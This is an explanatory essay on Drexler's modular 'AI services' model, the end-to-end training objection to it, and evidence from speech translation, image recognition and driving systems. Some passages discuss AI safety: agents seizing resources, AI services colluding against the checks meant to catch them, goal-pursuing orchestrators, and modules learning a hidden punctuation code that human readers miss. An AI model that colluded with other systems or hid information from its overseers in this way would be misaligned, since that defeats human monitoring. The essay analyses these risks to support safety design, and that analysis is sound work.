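# Modular AI services versus integrated agents: the end-to-end training objection and the coordination reply

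## What are modular AI services, and what is the objection to them?

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of advanced AI in which general ability comes from a large and growing collection of AI systems, each with a limited job. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his earlier work on nanotechnology, described the model most fully in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report he wrote at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Earlier writers, from the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s to Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014), had mostly pictured a very capable AI as a single agent that pursues goals and improves itself. Drexler thought this picture was too narrow, and that such agents would be riskier and less useful than people supposed.

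His main critics grant that such a collection of services could exist and would probably come first, but they doubt that it would last. They think one integrated system, trained as a whole, will eventually do the same work better and replace the services.

### Services and agents

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. A service delivers a bounded result using bounded resources and time. Internet search and speech recognition are examples. The functions inside a self-driving car are also services. One component turns camera images into a description of the road, another plans a path from that description, and a third steers.

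Engineers call an arrangement like the one in the car a pipeline, or cascade. Its parts are built or trained separately, and each passes its output to the next. An interface is the defined channel through which one part passes information to another. In the car, the interface between vision and planning might carry a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. Services can also combine more loosely than in a pipeline, with one calling on many others as it needs them.

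A unified agent is a single system that plans and acts across many kinds of task. Drexler mainly criticizes a special case he calls the AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent, which also pursues long-term goals of its own and rewrites itself to get better at them. He does not object to agents in general. A robot that welds car doors acts in the world but is still a service, because someone else set its task and the task has an end.

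Drexler argues that a collection of limited AI services can provide general intelligence, because making a new service is itself a task that services can perform. When a task turns up that no existing service can do, some services can interpret the request, and others can design, train, test, monitor and upgrade a new service to meet it. AI research consists of tasks too, so services can take over more and more of it and speed up the making of further services, without any one system having to modify itself. When Drexler wrote, researchers were already using machine learning to search for better neural-network designs, though people still had to define what the search would cover.

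This arrangement separates learning a skill from exercising it, which go together in a human being. A released translation program can stay fixed while a separate development service gathers data from every copy in use, trains a successor and tests it before release. In Drexler's example, a thousand self-driving cars that pool their experience gather it a thousand times as fast as one car.

Drexler uses "comprehensive" to mean the same breadth of ability that others call "general", so by definition no task lies outside CAIS. A critic therefore has to argue that services would do some tasks badly or use too many resources, or that nobody could build such a collection of services at all.

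### The example of translation

Drexler's most frequent example is language translation. A translation system takes in text, produces text in another language, and is then finished. To translate any text superbly, it would need to know a great deal about history, chemistry, law, sport and what the characters in a novel want from each other, but that knowledge wouldn't give it anything more to do once the translation was done. A system can therefore have broad knowledge and a narrow task. Developing a better translator is also a bounded task that uses limited data and computing time and ends with a product to test.

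A unified agent could also translate, but translation would be only one of its activities. The same system might translate a contract, negotiate its terms, and use what it learned about the other party in next month's dealings.

Translation is an easy case for Drexler, though, because a translation task has a natural end, while running a company or a research programme doesn't. Drexler claims that such open-ended work can be divided into bounded tasks (consult the client, draft a plan, carry out a step, check the result), and much of the later argument is about how much is lost by dividing it this way.

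### Why the form matters for safety

Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would share certain subgoals, because almost any long-term goal is easier to reach for an agent that stays in existence, keeps its goal unchanged and acquires more resources. Writers on AI safety call this instrumental convergence, and it is the main reason they fear a capable agent even when its goal looks harmless. Drexler replies that the argument applies only to long-term goals. A system translating one sentence gains nothing from seizing more computers. If its developers also reward speed and efficiency, optimisation tends to remove planning that doesn't help with the task.

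Boundedness is one protection, and control over the information each service receives is another. Developers may have no idea how a neural network represents information, but they can know what information went into it, and a component can't pass on information it never had. A component can infer some things it wasn't given, but this only loosens the limit somewhat, since no system could work out the contents of an encyclopaedia article from physics alone.

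The channels between services also let people monitor what a system is doing. Drexler imagines a system that organises food production. People would expect it to call on services for cooking and delivery, but a request to a service that could help synthesise nerve poisons for use in food should set off an alarm. He adds that a system trained with access to an efficient outside resource will tend not to develop the same ability internally, so its use of that ability stays visible.

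Finally, services can check one another. Several systems propose answers while others look for faults, and a single honest critic can be enough to expose a deception. A common worry is that very capable systems would collude. Drexler thinks collusion is fragile when there are many participants with different training and information, opposed objectives and no memory of earlier rounds. It is easier when the participants are few, similar and able to observe one another's moves over repeated encounters. The conditions that make collusion fragile are demanding. Copies of one model that share a memory would come close to what he warns against, even if each copy had a different role.

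Drexler sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he doesn't claim that services are inherently safe. He expects someone to build an AGI agent unless others actively prevent it, because widespread AI services would make one easier to build. Bad actors could also use services, and coupled services could start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. Modularity gives people places to test, restrict and intervene, all of which depend on boundaries between the parts. The performance objection therefore bears on safety, because an interface that keeps information from a component may also keep it from doing its job well.

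### How the objection arose

The argument is older than the published report. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay online by August 2017, the writer Gwern Branwen considered a related proposal to confine AI to calculation and advice ("tool AI") and leave every action to people. He argued that such tools would be less capable and less valuable than AI systems that act for themselves. Drexler shared his text in instalments between December 2016 and November 2018. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah later recalled that he and many others kept raising end-to-end training in reply to the drafts. End-to-end training means adjusting all the parts of a system together to improve its final output, without separate targets for the steps in between.

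The report came out in January 2019 and drew several replies that year. Shah summarised it but disagreed, because he thought deep learning had shown that an end-to-end approach, wherever possible, beats a structured one. Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, reached broadly similar conclusions in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) before reading Shah's summary. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. The economist Robin Hanson replied in February. His *How lumpy AI services?* (2019) opened with Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would concentrate each industry in one dominant firm.

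Drexler returned to his report in 2023, after large language models had changed the field. He judged that its abstract model still fitted events well, although the technology had diverged far from what he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. By his account, this significantly but not decisively weakened his argument that giving one system general abilities would make it much harder to build. He conceded that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought, but he still knew of no persuasive case for preferring powerful unified agents.

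### Three claims in one objection

The simplest form of the objection is that systems trained end to end work better, so integrated agents will outcompete modular services. This argument contains three claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

1. *The training claim.* On a given task, a system trained end to end performs better than one assembled from separately built parts.
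2. *The generality claim.* Across many tasks, one general system performs better than a collection of specialists.
3. *The displacement claim.* Competition will therefore replace services with integrated agents.

The training claim is compatible with CAIS. A neural translation system is a single network that learns from pairs of sentences, and Drexler counts end-to-end training among the ordinary ways of making a service. Opaque specialist systems, each trained end to end for one bounded job, would still be services. The claim counts against CAIS only when training merges the services themselves, because the interfaces between them then disappear. Shah expects the integrated system to win on any particular task given enough computation, data and model size, but he grants that a structured system will cope better with situations unlike those in its training.

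Critics support the generality claim by pointing to abilities that many tasks share. Ngo notes that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so merging services that need the same faculties would be efficient. Drexler's own favourite example includes a small case of such merging. Google's researchers trained one network to translate between twelve pairs of languages with no more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) than the 278 million in their single-pair model, and its quality came reasonably close to that of the best single-pair systems. Even if the generality claim is true, services could still exist in another form. When thousands of customers send separate, bounded requests to the same general language model, each job is still a service. Drexler made this point in 2023, writing that general capabilities can support focused roles.

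The displacement claim requires more than the other two claims. The integrated system's lead must be large enough to outweigh what buyers lose by giving up parts they can test, replace and inspect, and laws or agreements must not prevent the switch. Ngo thinks it unwise to rely on global coordination to stop people from building agents with unlimited goals, because people are generally bad at coordination. He was also sympathetic to the view that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single superhuman AGI appeared, and Shah expected services first and integrated systems later. Since both sides predicted that services would come first, today's market full of AI services doesn't count against the critics.

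### Shah's two axes

After the report appeared, Shah and Drexler exchanged emails about it, and Shah came to think that his phrase "monolithic AGI agent" had combined two questions, which he separated into two axes. The first is whether AI systems will be modular, structured and transparent or integrated and opaque, which he treats as a matter of degree. The second is whether systems at the integrated end will pursue long-term goals, with all the dangers of the classic AGI agent, or stick to bounded tasks.

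The two men disagreed on the first axis. Shah expected modular systems to come first on any given task and integrated ones to replace them gradually. He wasn't sure they disagreed much on the second axis. He found it reasonable to predict that even integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks and not search widely for long-term plans. His remaining worry was inner optimisers, which are planning processes that arise inside a network during training and aim at something its developers never chose.

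An integrated system with bounded tasks is thus possible, though it doesn't fit the usual positions well. It would lack the motive for seizing resources that makes the AGI agent frightening. But it would also lack most of the inspection points that Drexler's safety case relies on because, as Shah observed, people can no longer easily tell what information a given part does not have.

The axes leave open whether a modular system might pursue long-term goals, and Ngo thought it might. The services need an orchestrator, a component that splits up large tasks, assigns the pieces and combines the results. It would need broad knowledge of the world and might have to follow a plan over a very long period. If it had a goal of its own, it would use every service under it to pursue that goal. Ngo guessed that Drexler would answer by building the orchestrator itself out of bounded services. In that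 case, Ngo wrote, the real disagreement is about how well such an orchestrator could compete.

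## Why can a system trained end to end beat one built from separate parts?

How well a collection of services can compete depends partly on how much performance it loses when people build its parts separately. Even a two-part pipeline that does a single task can lose performance this way.

### Two modules, trained in two ways

The first module, f, takes an input x, such as a speech recording, and produces an intermediate result, such as a transcript. The second module, g, turns that result into the final output, such as a translation, so the whole system computes g(f(x)). Training adjusts the numbers inside the modules to reduce a loss, a score that rises as the outputs get worse.

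Staged training gives each module its own target. Here z is the correct intermediate result, y is the correct final output, A is the loss on intermediate results, and L is the loss on final outputs.

- Stage one: choose f to make the average of A(f(x), z) as small as possible.
- Stage two: keep f fixed and choose g to make the average of L(g(f(x)), y) as small as possible.

Joint training, which is the same thing as end-to-end training, has a single step and never uses z:

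- Choose f and g together to make the average of L(g(f(x)), y) as small as possible.

The usual training method is gradient descent. The computer calculates the gradient, which is how a small change in each adjustable number would affect the loss. It then changes the numbers slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats. In joint training, this calculation runs backwards from the final output through the translation step g and into the transcription step f, so a bad translation also changes how the system transcribes.

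If both methods use the same two networks, joint training searches over every possible pair of f and g, including the pair that staged training finds. The best joint solution therefore can't have a higher loss L than the staged one. It will usually have a lower loss, because A and L rarely weight mistakes the same way. A transcriber that loses a point for every wrong word is penalized equally for missing "not" and missing "well", although missing "not" harms the translation far more.

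This proof compares the best possible solutions, so it assumes unlimited data and a training procedure that finds the best pair. It also assumes that the system will run under the same conditions it was trained in. Most of the case for separate parts comes from situations where one of these assumptions fails.

The gain can be large. Clarke Hall, Xiotidis and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end optimisation of HEP triggers*, studied the filters that decide which particle collisions a high-energy physics experiment should keep. Their test system compresses an image from the detector, removes noise, groups the remaining energy into clusters and calibrates each cluster's momentum. They trained two versions on simulated collisions from the same initial values, one step by step with the earlier steps frozen, and the other all at once. When both versions let through one unwanted event in a thousand,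 the version trained step by step kept 14% of one kind of Higgs boson event and the version trained all at once kept 50%.

Some of the joint system's intermediate results were worse when judged on their own. Its noise remover let through more noisy pixels, though it made them fainter, and its momentum estimates were less accurate at low values. Joint training gave up some measurement precision to improve the final decision, which staged training cannot do. The joint system did slightly worse when selecting events by the summed momentum of all clusters, which neither version was trained to use for selection. It kept 19% of the same events, against 21% for the staged version.

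Clarke Hall and colleagues were testing their own method, and only on simulated data. Other comparisons show a smaller gain from joint training. *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (2026) studies machines that pool their sensor detections over a channel of limited capacity. Training the detector and the compression module together gave an average precision of 0.52, while training the detector first gave 0.49.

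The physics example also shows that a jointly trained system can still have modules. The four steps still passed recognisable physical quantities to one another, because the designers had built the system to require it.

### Information lost at an interface

The argument so far has kept the architecture fixed. An integrated system can gain more if it has no narrow interface in the middle.

In an invented example, f transcribes a recording without noting the speaker's tone, and g translates the transcript. In 20% of recordings, tone decides which of two translations is right, for example because the speaker may be sarcastic. The two tones are equally likely, whatever the words. Even a perfect transcriber followed by a perfect translator will be right in only 90% of cases, the 80% where tone doesn't matter plus half of the remaining 20%. More data or a larger g won't help, because g receives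 the same words whether a remark is sincere or sarcastic. A system that learns directly from recordings and their translations doesn't have this ceiling.

Joint training alone doesn't remove the ceiling if the channel can carry only an ordinary transcript, but the modules may learn a way around that restriction. If f is free to choose its punctuation, it could learn to put an unusual mark after every sarcastic sentence, and g could learn to read the mark. Translations would improve, but the transcript would then contain information that its human readers didn't know about. If someone noticed that tone mattered, the designers could also add a field for it to the interface. That would recover the missing ten points and keep the modules separate.

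A module can also discard information that later modules need, even when it does its own task correctly. Suppose a bakery's customers want 100 cakes on half of all days and none on the others, unpredictably. Each unsold cake costs the baker £1 and each missed sale costs £3. A forecasting module trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, 50, and a planning module that relies on the forecast will order 50 cakes, at an expected cost of £100 a day. Ordering 100 would cost only £50 a day on average, but the planning module can't calculate this because the forecast leaves out how demand varies. A forecaster trained jointly with the planner to minimise cost would learn to output 100, which is less accurate as a forecast but halves the expected cost.

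*The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (2021) analyses this kind of loss formally. It assumes that each approach makes the best possible predictions for its own objective, so any gap between them comes from what the first stage was trained to predict rather than from a shortage of data.

### Errors that multiply

Pipelines also accumulate errors. If ten stages each succeed 98% of the time, their errors are independent, and a single error spoils the result, the pipeline succeeds about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

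Joint training can reduce the damage because later stages learn from the flawed results they will actually receive, and earlier stages learn to avoid mistakes that later ones can't repair. Staged training can also provide the first benefit if engineers train g on the real output of f, as in the scheme above, rather than on perfect transcripts. Checks between stages also help. If they caught and corrected half of all errors, each stage would in effect succeed 99% of the time and the pipeline about 90% of the time.

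The 82% figure also assumes that the whole system fails if any one part fails. Parts can instead back one another up, so that the system fails only when several of them fail together. Multiplying their chances of failure then favours the modular system, which is the basis of a well-known argument for separate parts.

### How much data each approach needs

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, asked how many examples a developer needs to trust a system that must almost never fail (*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, 2016). If the permitted failure rate is ε, checking that a finished end-to-end system meets it takes on the order of 1/ε examples, because a far smaller sample would probably contain no failures to count. Training the system would probably take much more data.

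A modular system can avoid this if a serious failure requires several things to go wrong at once. In their example, one module detects vehicles anywhere in the camera image and another reacts to those in a dangerous position. The car is in danger when a vehicle is in a dangerous position and the detector misses it. If these two events are roughly independent, the probability of both is about the product of their separate probabilities. Developers can measure each probability from ordinary driving, most of which involves no danger.

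Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call one event c-approximately independent of others if it is at most c times as likely when the others occur. If three events each have a probability of about one in a million, and c = 1.1, the chance that all three coincide is at most about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By their formula, tens of millions of examples are enough to establish the three separate rates with 99% confidence, while checking the combined rate directly would take nearly 10¹⁸. The difference grows exponentially with the number of events that have to coincide, which is why they claim that end-to-end training can need exponentially more data.

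Their result depends on two assumptions. The first is approximate independence, which they defend by pointing out that a vehicle directly ahead is close and so easier to detect, and that the unusual vehicles a detector tends to miss are more often at the roadside. But a snowstorm that blinds the camera and the radar together would break this assumption. The second is that the whole system almost never fails when all its modules have worked. The transcript example violates this badly, since both modules are perfect and the system still gets 10% of its translations wrong. Their proof therefore suits a problem that engineers already know how to divide, and it can't be used to tell whether they have divided it well.

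More recent theory examines the value of intermediate labels separately from these assumptions about failure. It studies a model that applies the same learned rule at each of many steps to reach an answer, much as a language model writes out its reasoning. The trainer can show the model every step or only the final answer. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of rules, the amount of data needed doesn't depend on the number of steps when the model sees all of them, but can grow in proportion to that number when it sees only final answers. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) puts an upper bound on the extra data needed, which can be large but doesn't explode as the chain gets longer. For M steps and a permitted error of ε, learning from final answers takes at most roughly 40M/ε times as many examples as learning from full chains to a stricter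 standard of accuracy.

An end-to-end learner sometimes needs less data. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a family of rules that differ in many details but all give the same answer when applied twice. A learner that only has to produce that final answer has nothing to learn, even though learning the rule itself may take a great many examples. The case is artificial, but staged training can waste data in the same way when it perfects details of an intermediate result that the final output never uses.

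### When joint training fails to learn

Even with enough data, joint training may not find the good solution available to it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, showed this with a puzzle made of small images, each containing one line that sloped up or down. The system received k images at once and had to report whether the number of lines sloping in one of those directions was odd or even. One network scored each image and a second combined the scores.

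When the researchers also gave the first network the correct slope direction for each line during training, the system learned quickly for every k they tried. With only the final odd-or-even answer, it learned for one and two images but made no progress with three, even after eight times as many training steps. They traced the failure to the gradients. Changing the judgement of any single image flips the final answer, so the answer provides almost no information about an individual image until the system judges the others well. In an idealised version of the puzzle, they proved that the useful signal in the gradient shrinks exponentially as k grows.

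Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, found similar trouble in networks with only a few hundred adjustable numbers. A single module easily learned to copy one of ten symbols through a narrow channel. When he chained modules and trained them together, each additional module multiplied the training effort by about ten. With five modules, eight out of ten runs had still not succeeded after a billion gradient computations.

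He also built a planner for a simple board game, in which one module predicted the results of moves and another chose them. Each module learned easily when trained alone, but when trained together they found a solution in 47 runs out of 100. Joint training often failed because the predictor depended on the other module to explore the board, and exploring did not help that module until the predictions were good.

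Glasmachers called his examples somewhat contrived, and he didn't claim a general method for training modules separately. Much deeper networks than his now train reliably from end to end, partly because shortcut connections, which his stacks lacked, carry signals past each layer. Still, better technique probably can't remove all of the difficulty. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) reports a proof that, for some simple models, learning from final answers is computationally hard under standard assumptions even when learning each step is easy.

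The problem also appears when developers train AI agents. If the part that plans and the part that carries out the plan both learn from one final reward, it is hard to tell whether a failure came from a bad plan or a badly formatted command. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey, describes systems in which developers train only the planner and leave the other part fixed. According to the survey, this makes learning more stable and uses substantially less data.

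Engineers can combine the methods. In the line puzzle, the successful version kept the final objective and added a second one for the intermediate labels. This requires people who know what the intermediate results should be and are willing to label them.

### Shah's crossover

Shah claimed in 2019 that an integrated system beats a modular one at any particular task once it has enough resources. He supported this with the histories of several fields and with some intuitions. He thought people understand one another far better through implicit judgement than through the explicit theories of psychology, which divide the mind into named parts. He also guessed that people divide large tasks into orderly steps only because their brains are too limited to do without them, but neither intuition is strong evidence about machines.

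About two years later he put the claim more carefully. For each task, there is some level of data, computation and model size above which the end-to-end system performs better on the training distribution, the mix of cases in its training data. Below that level, the structured system usually performs better. The level is higher for harder tasks.

Suppose a staged system trained on n examples has an error rate of 0.10 + 10/n, and a jointly trained system has an error rate of 0.02 + 100/n. The staged system learns quickly, but its error rate can never fall below 10%, the same floor as in the transcript example. The joint system has a much higher error rate when n is small, but its error rate approaches 2% as n grows.

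| Training examples (n) | Staged error | Joint error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15% | 52% |
| 500 | 12% | 22% |
| 1,125 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 10,000 | 10.1% | 3% |

The curves cross where 90/n = 0.08, at n = 1,125. For a harder task, with 1,000 instead of 100 in the joint curve, they cross at n = 12,375. Shah expected data, computation and model size to keep growing. At any given time, structured systems would then be doing the hardest tasks AI could manage and integrated systems would be taking over the easier ones, while people kept finding still harder tasks for structured systems to start on. He expected this pattern to hold until AI was a little beyond human level, and he made no prediction after that.

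The crossing depends on the staged system having a higher error floor. If its interface lost nothing that mattered, its error might be 0.02 + 10/n, and it would stay ahead at every value of n. So Shah's claim holds only if resources grow and real interfaces keep discarding something useful, however well people design them.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, proved something similar for decisions based on statistical models, such as how much stock a shop should order. The staged approach fits a model of demand and then chooses the best order for that model. The joint approach picks the version of the model whose orders would have cost the least on past data. The joint approach does better when the model is wrong enough, but when the model is nearly right, the staged approach can be better at avoiding very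 costly decisions because it makes fuller use of limited data.

Comparing the two methods by number of examples can mislead, though, because their examples take different amounts of work to collect. A joint system needs only inputs and final outputs, which may already exist in large numbers, while a staged system may need people to label every intermediate result. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge this advantage of end-to-end training. If final outputs are easy enough to collect, the joint system could become the better choice well before the point where the curves cross.

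The restriction to the training distribution matters more. Shah granted that structured systems do better outside it, and the translation example suggests why. Suppose the joint system has learned to use tone and gets everything right, and its owners then take it to a region where the tone that signalled sarcasm signals sincerity. It will be wrong in the 20% of cases that depend on tone, so its accuracy will fall to 80%. The pipeline never used tone, so its accuracy stays at 90%. A structured system can also fail in new conditions, for instance when its transcriber was not trained on a speaker's accent. But its engineers can then test the transcriber by itself and replace it without retraining the translator.

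### How "The Bitter Lesson" differs

People often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019), in support of end-to-end training. Sutton argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. In chess, researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game, but the machine that defeated the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton describes a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each case, human knowledge helped at first and later held progress back.

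This resembles Shah's crossover, since one approach leads early and another overtakes it as resources grow. But Sutton was comparing computation with built-in knowledge, while Shah was comparing integrated systems with structured ones. The chess machine won by search, and Sutton notes that learning played little part, so its win gives little support to end-to-end training. A pipeline whose modules all learn from enormous datasets, without hand-written rules, also fits Sutton's advice fairly well. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*, taking Sutton's message to be that more computation and less built-in knowledge always win.

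When engineers decide that a speech translator should pass written words from one module to the next, they build in a human theory of what in speech carries meaning. If Sutton is right, that theory will help while data and computation are scarce but hold the system back once they are plentiful. However, his argument counts only against hand-designed interfaces, so a developer could accept it and still keep separate modules by letting them learn what to pass to each other.

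## Where has end-to-end training replaced modular systems, and where has it not?

In 2019, Shah argued that end-to-end systems beat structured ones. He thought they had already replaced structured systems in computer vision and language processing and were starting to do so in robotics. He was right about image recognition, speech transcription and text translation. But in speech translation, pipelines still compete closely with single models, and in automated driving, many of the leading research designs keep their modules and train them together. Each of these cases involves one task or a few closely related ones, so they test the training claim but provide little evidence about the generality claim.

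### Three settled cases

Until 2012, the best image-recognition systems worked in two steps. Hand-written programs measured features such as the directions of edges, and a classifier then learned to name the object from those measurements. In that year's ImageNet contest, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a single network trained directly on the pixels of about 1.2 million labelled images. The network's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. This case also fits Sutton's argument well, because the network replaced a hand-written module.

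Speech recognition took longer. Conventional systems combined an acoustic model, which identified speech sounds, with a pronunciation dictionary and a language model that favoured likely sequences of words. In 2015 William Chan and colleagues built a single network that got 14.1% of words wrong on Google voice searches, or 10.3% when a separate language model rescored its output. The best conventional system got 8.0% wrong. Two years later Google's researchers trained an improved network on 12,500 hours of speech and reported an error rate of 5.6%, again with rescoring, against 6.7% for their best conventional system.

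Text translation moved to end-to-end training at about the same time. Older systems learned a table of phrase translations, a model of word order and a model of fluent output, then added up their scores. In 2016 Google began replacing its older system with a single network. Human raters comparing the two on simple, isolated sentences found about 60% fewer errors in the network's translations.

In all three fields, large numbers of matched inputs and outputs already existed or were fairly cheap to produce. An occasional mistake did little harm, and few users needed to see the intermediate steps.

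### Speech translation before large language models

The alternative to the transcribe-then-translate pipeline is a direct model, which goes straight from the recording to the translated text. Researchers have mostly compared the two by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation's.

*Sequence-to-Sequence Models Can Directly Translate Foreign Speech* (2017) describes an early success of the direct approach, a network trained without any Spanish transcripts to translate Spanish telephone conversations into English. It scored about 1.8 BLEU points higher than a pipeline of separate transcription and translation models. In many of the pipeline's failures, the transcription model had added or dropped a word that changed the meaning, and the translation model could not correct the error.

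This lead did not carry over to the regular contest between systems at the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT). *Tight Integrated End-to-End Training for Cascaded Speech Translation* (2020) reports that in 2018 the winning pipeline scored 26.0 for English to German, while the winning direct model scored 20.1.

Differences in training data explain much of this reversal. *NeurST* (2020), which presents a toolkit for building both kinds of system, found that direct models did better when trained on small collections of translated speech. With the much larger datasets that IWSLT allowed, the pipeline led by 1.7 points. *GigaST* (2022) reports a cleaner version of the same test, using 10,000 hours of speech with machine translations. Direct models did better when both approaches learned from the same material, but the pipeline led by about 2 points once its translator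 could also learn from ordinary translated text.

More data favoured the pipeline, the reverse of Shah's crossover, because only the pipeline could readily use the extra data. Transcribed speech and translated text are plentiful, but recordings paired with translations are rare. Shah could answer that the direct model would win with enough paired recordings. That may be true, but the supply of data has never grown evenly for both approaches.

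The 2020 work on tight integration also tested a compromise that kept a separate transcriber and translator but trained them together. The transcriber passed on a probability for each possible word instead of choosing one. This system scored 28.1 on the English-German test, compared with 27.3 for the ordinary pipeline and 21.6 for the direct model. When the transcriber had to choose single words, the result was identical to the ordinary pipeline's. Joint training helped, but most of the lead over the direct model came from using separate modules.

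Over the next few years, direct models largely caught up. *The YiTrans End-to-End Speech Translation System for IWSLT 2022 Offline Shared Task* (2022) describes a direct entry that roughly matched its developers' pipeline for English to German and trailed it by less than a point for English to Chinese. *Long-form Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2023) reports that pipelines still had the best results in 2022 and 2023 when systems could process a whole recording before translating. In simultaneous translation, where a direct model avoids the delay of passing text between two parts, the two approaches performed about equally well.

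The IWSLT organisers made the 2023 speech translation contest harder by including non-native speakers, specialised vocabulary and spontaneous speech, as *Evaluating the IWSLT2023 Speech Translation Tasks* (2024) describes. *Findings of the IWSLT 2024 Evaluation Campaign* (2024) states that it was still unclear whether pipelines or end-to-end systems were more effective. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) reports that pipelines outperformed end-to-end systems in both the 2024 and 2025 contests, especially pipelines that used a large language model as the translator.

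### Speech translation with large language models

Language models have also changed the integrated side. A speech language model joins an audio encoder, which turns sound into lists of numbers, to a language model that can process those numbers much as it processes words, so no transcript has to pass between them. Papi and colleagues compared six such models with twelve pipelines and four direct models, all with fewer than 32 billion parameters. They used 16 sets of recordings covering 13 language pairs and varied conditions, including accents, background noise, stuttering, emotional speech and whole lectures.

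Pipelines were judged the most reliable overall. Most of the speech language models did worse than good pipelines on ordinary speech, but the two best, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, matched or beat those pipelines on several tests. Direct models without a large language model generally came last.

A fairer test of integration holds the language model constant. Qwen3-Omni is built on a language model called Qwen3, so the researchers also fed the output of four different transcribers into a Qwen3 model. The table gives scores on ordinary speech from xCOMET, a program that estimates translation quality on a scale of 0 to 100. The pipeline score for each test is the best of the four.

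| Recordings | Direction | Qwen3-Omni | Best pipeline with Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read sentences (FLEURS) | from English | 94.4 | 93.1 |
| Read sentences (FLEURS) | into English | 93.5 | 92.1 |
| Volunteers' recordings (CoVoST2) | from English | 87.7 | 88.3 |
| Volunteers' recordings (CoVoST2) | into English | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| European Parliament | from English | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| European Parliament | into English | 87.4 | 87.9 |
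| YouTube clips (WMT) | from English | 66.3 | 65.0 |

The integrated model leads on five of the seven tests, but always by less than 2 points. At a 2-point difference, people agree with xCOMET's ranking about 90% of the time. Against the pipeline that uses only the Whisper transcriber, the integrated model leads on every test, by up to 3.6 points. Part of the pipelines' strength therefore comes from switching transcribers to suit the recording. The table somewhat overstates this strength, since a real user would have to choose the transcriber before seeing the scores.

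Human judges also found a small difference. Native speakers rated 60 passages in each of eight language pairs, and the average scores were 81.7 for a strong pipeline, 80.4 for Voxtral and 78.3 for a direct model. The ranking varied a good deal between language pairs, and the direct model was clearly the best at translating English to Spanish.

The results under difficult conditions only partly fit the theory of lost information. Background noise hurt pipelines more than integrated models, because the transcribers often invented words and the translators, which had no access to the recording, repeated or exaggerated the mistakes. But pipelines did better on emotional speech, even though transcripts leave out the speaker's tone, which should give integrated models the advantage. Only Qwen3-Omni kept up with them. The scoring may partly explain this result, because xCOMET evaluates only text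 and can't measure whether a translation has captured the tone. However, a model with access to the speaker's tone doesn't necessarily learn to use it.

The pipelines could also be repaired by replacing one component, which is harder to do in an integrated model. Papi and colleagues measured how much better each system handled references to men than to women when translating occupation names. With Whisper as the transcriber and Gemma 3 as the translator, the gap was 26% in men's favour. When they replaced only the translator, using a specialised translation model called Tower+, the gap became about 4% in women's favour. *SpeechT* (2025), a report from a training programme for speech-translation developers, gives a similar reason for using pipelines, which is that a developer can put in a translator built for legal or medical language.

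The winning speech language models are still partly modular. Developers usually build them from an existing audio encoder and an existing language model, then train a connection between the two. Voxtral, for example, uses the same encoder as the Whisper pipelines. These models replace the readable transcript between speech recognition and translation with an interface that people can't read.

### What "end-to-end" means in driving

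Driving is a useful test of Shah's claim about robotics because researchers have tested systems with several degrees of integration on the same recordings. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) names the joint training of perception and planning as the main advantage of end-to-end systems over modular ones.

The label "end-to-end" covers two very different designs. Some driving systems go from camera images to a planned path without having to output the positions of other cars. Others train all their components together but still produce detections, maps and predictions as intermediate outputs, each with its own training target. Only the first removes the modules that Drexler cares about, and it has had the weaker record in published research. *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes early systems without intermediate targets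 as hard to interpret and hard to train.

The best-known system of the second kind is UniAD. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes its five modules, which were trained together as one network. One module tracks other road users, another maps the road, a third predicts where each road user will go, a fourth predicts which patches of ground will be occupied, and the fifth plans the car's path. The modules pass one another lists of learned numbers, which can carry more information than a box drawn around a car. People can also read the tracks, maps and forecasts that the modules produce.

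Even here, Hu and colleagues trained the perception modules first and then the whole network, because they found this more stable. They then removed modules to see what each contributed. They tested on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and measured how far the planned path strayed from the human driver's and how often it would have hit something.

| Design | Average distance from human path | Collision rate |
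|---|---|---|
| Shared network with a separate output for each task | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Planner with no intermediate tasks | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| UniAD without the occupancy module | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| Full UniAD | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

The full system had 44% fewer collisions than the planner that skipped the intermediate tasks. It also did far better than a network that shared its early layers between tasks but never passed the results of one task to the next. These comparisons didn't include a pipeline of separately trained modules, so they are better evidence for keeping intermediate tasks than for training them jointly.

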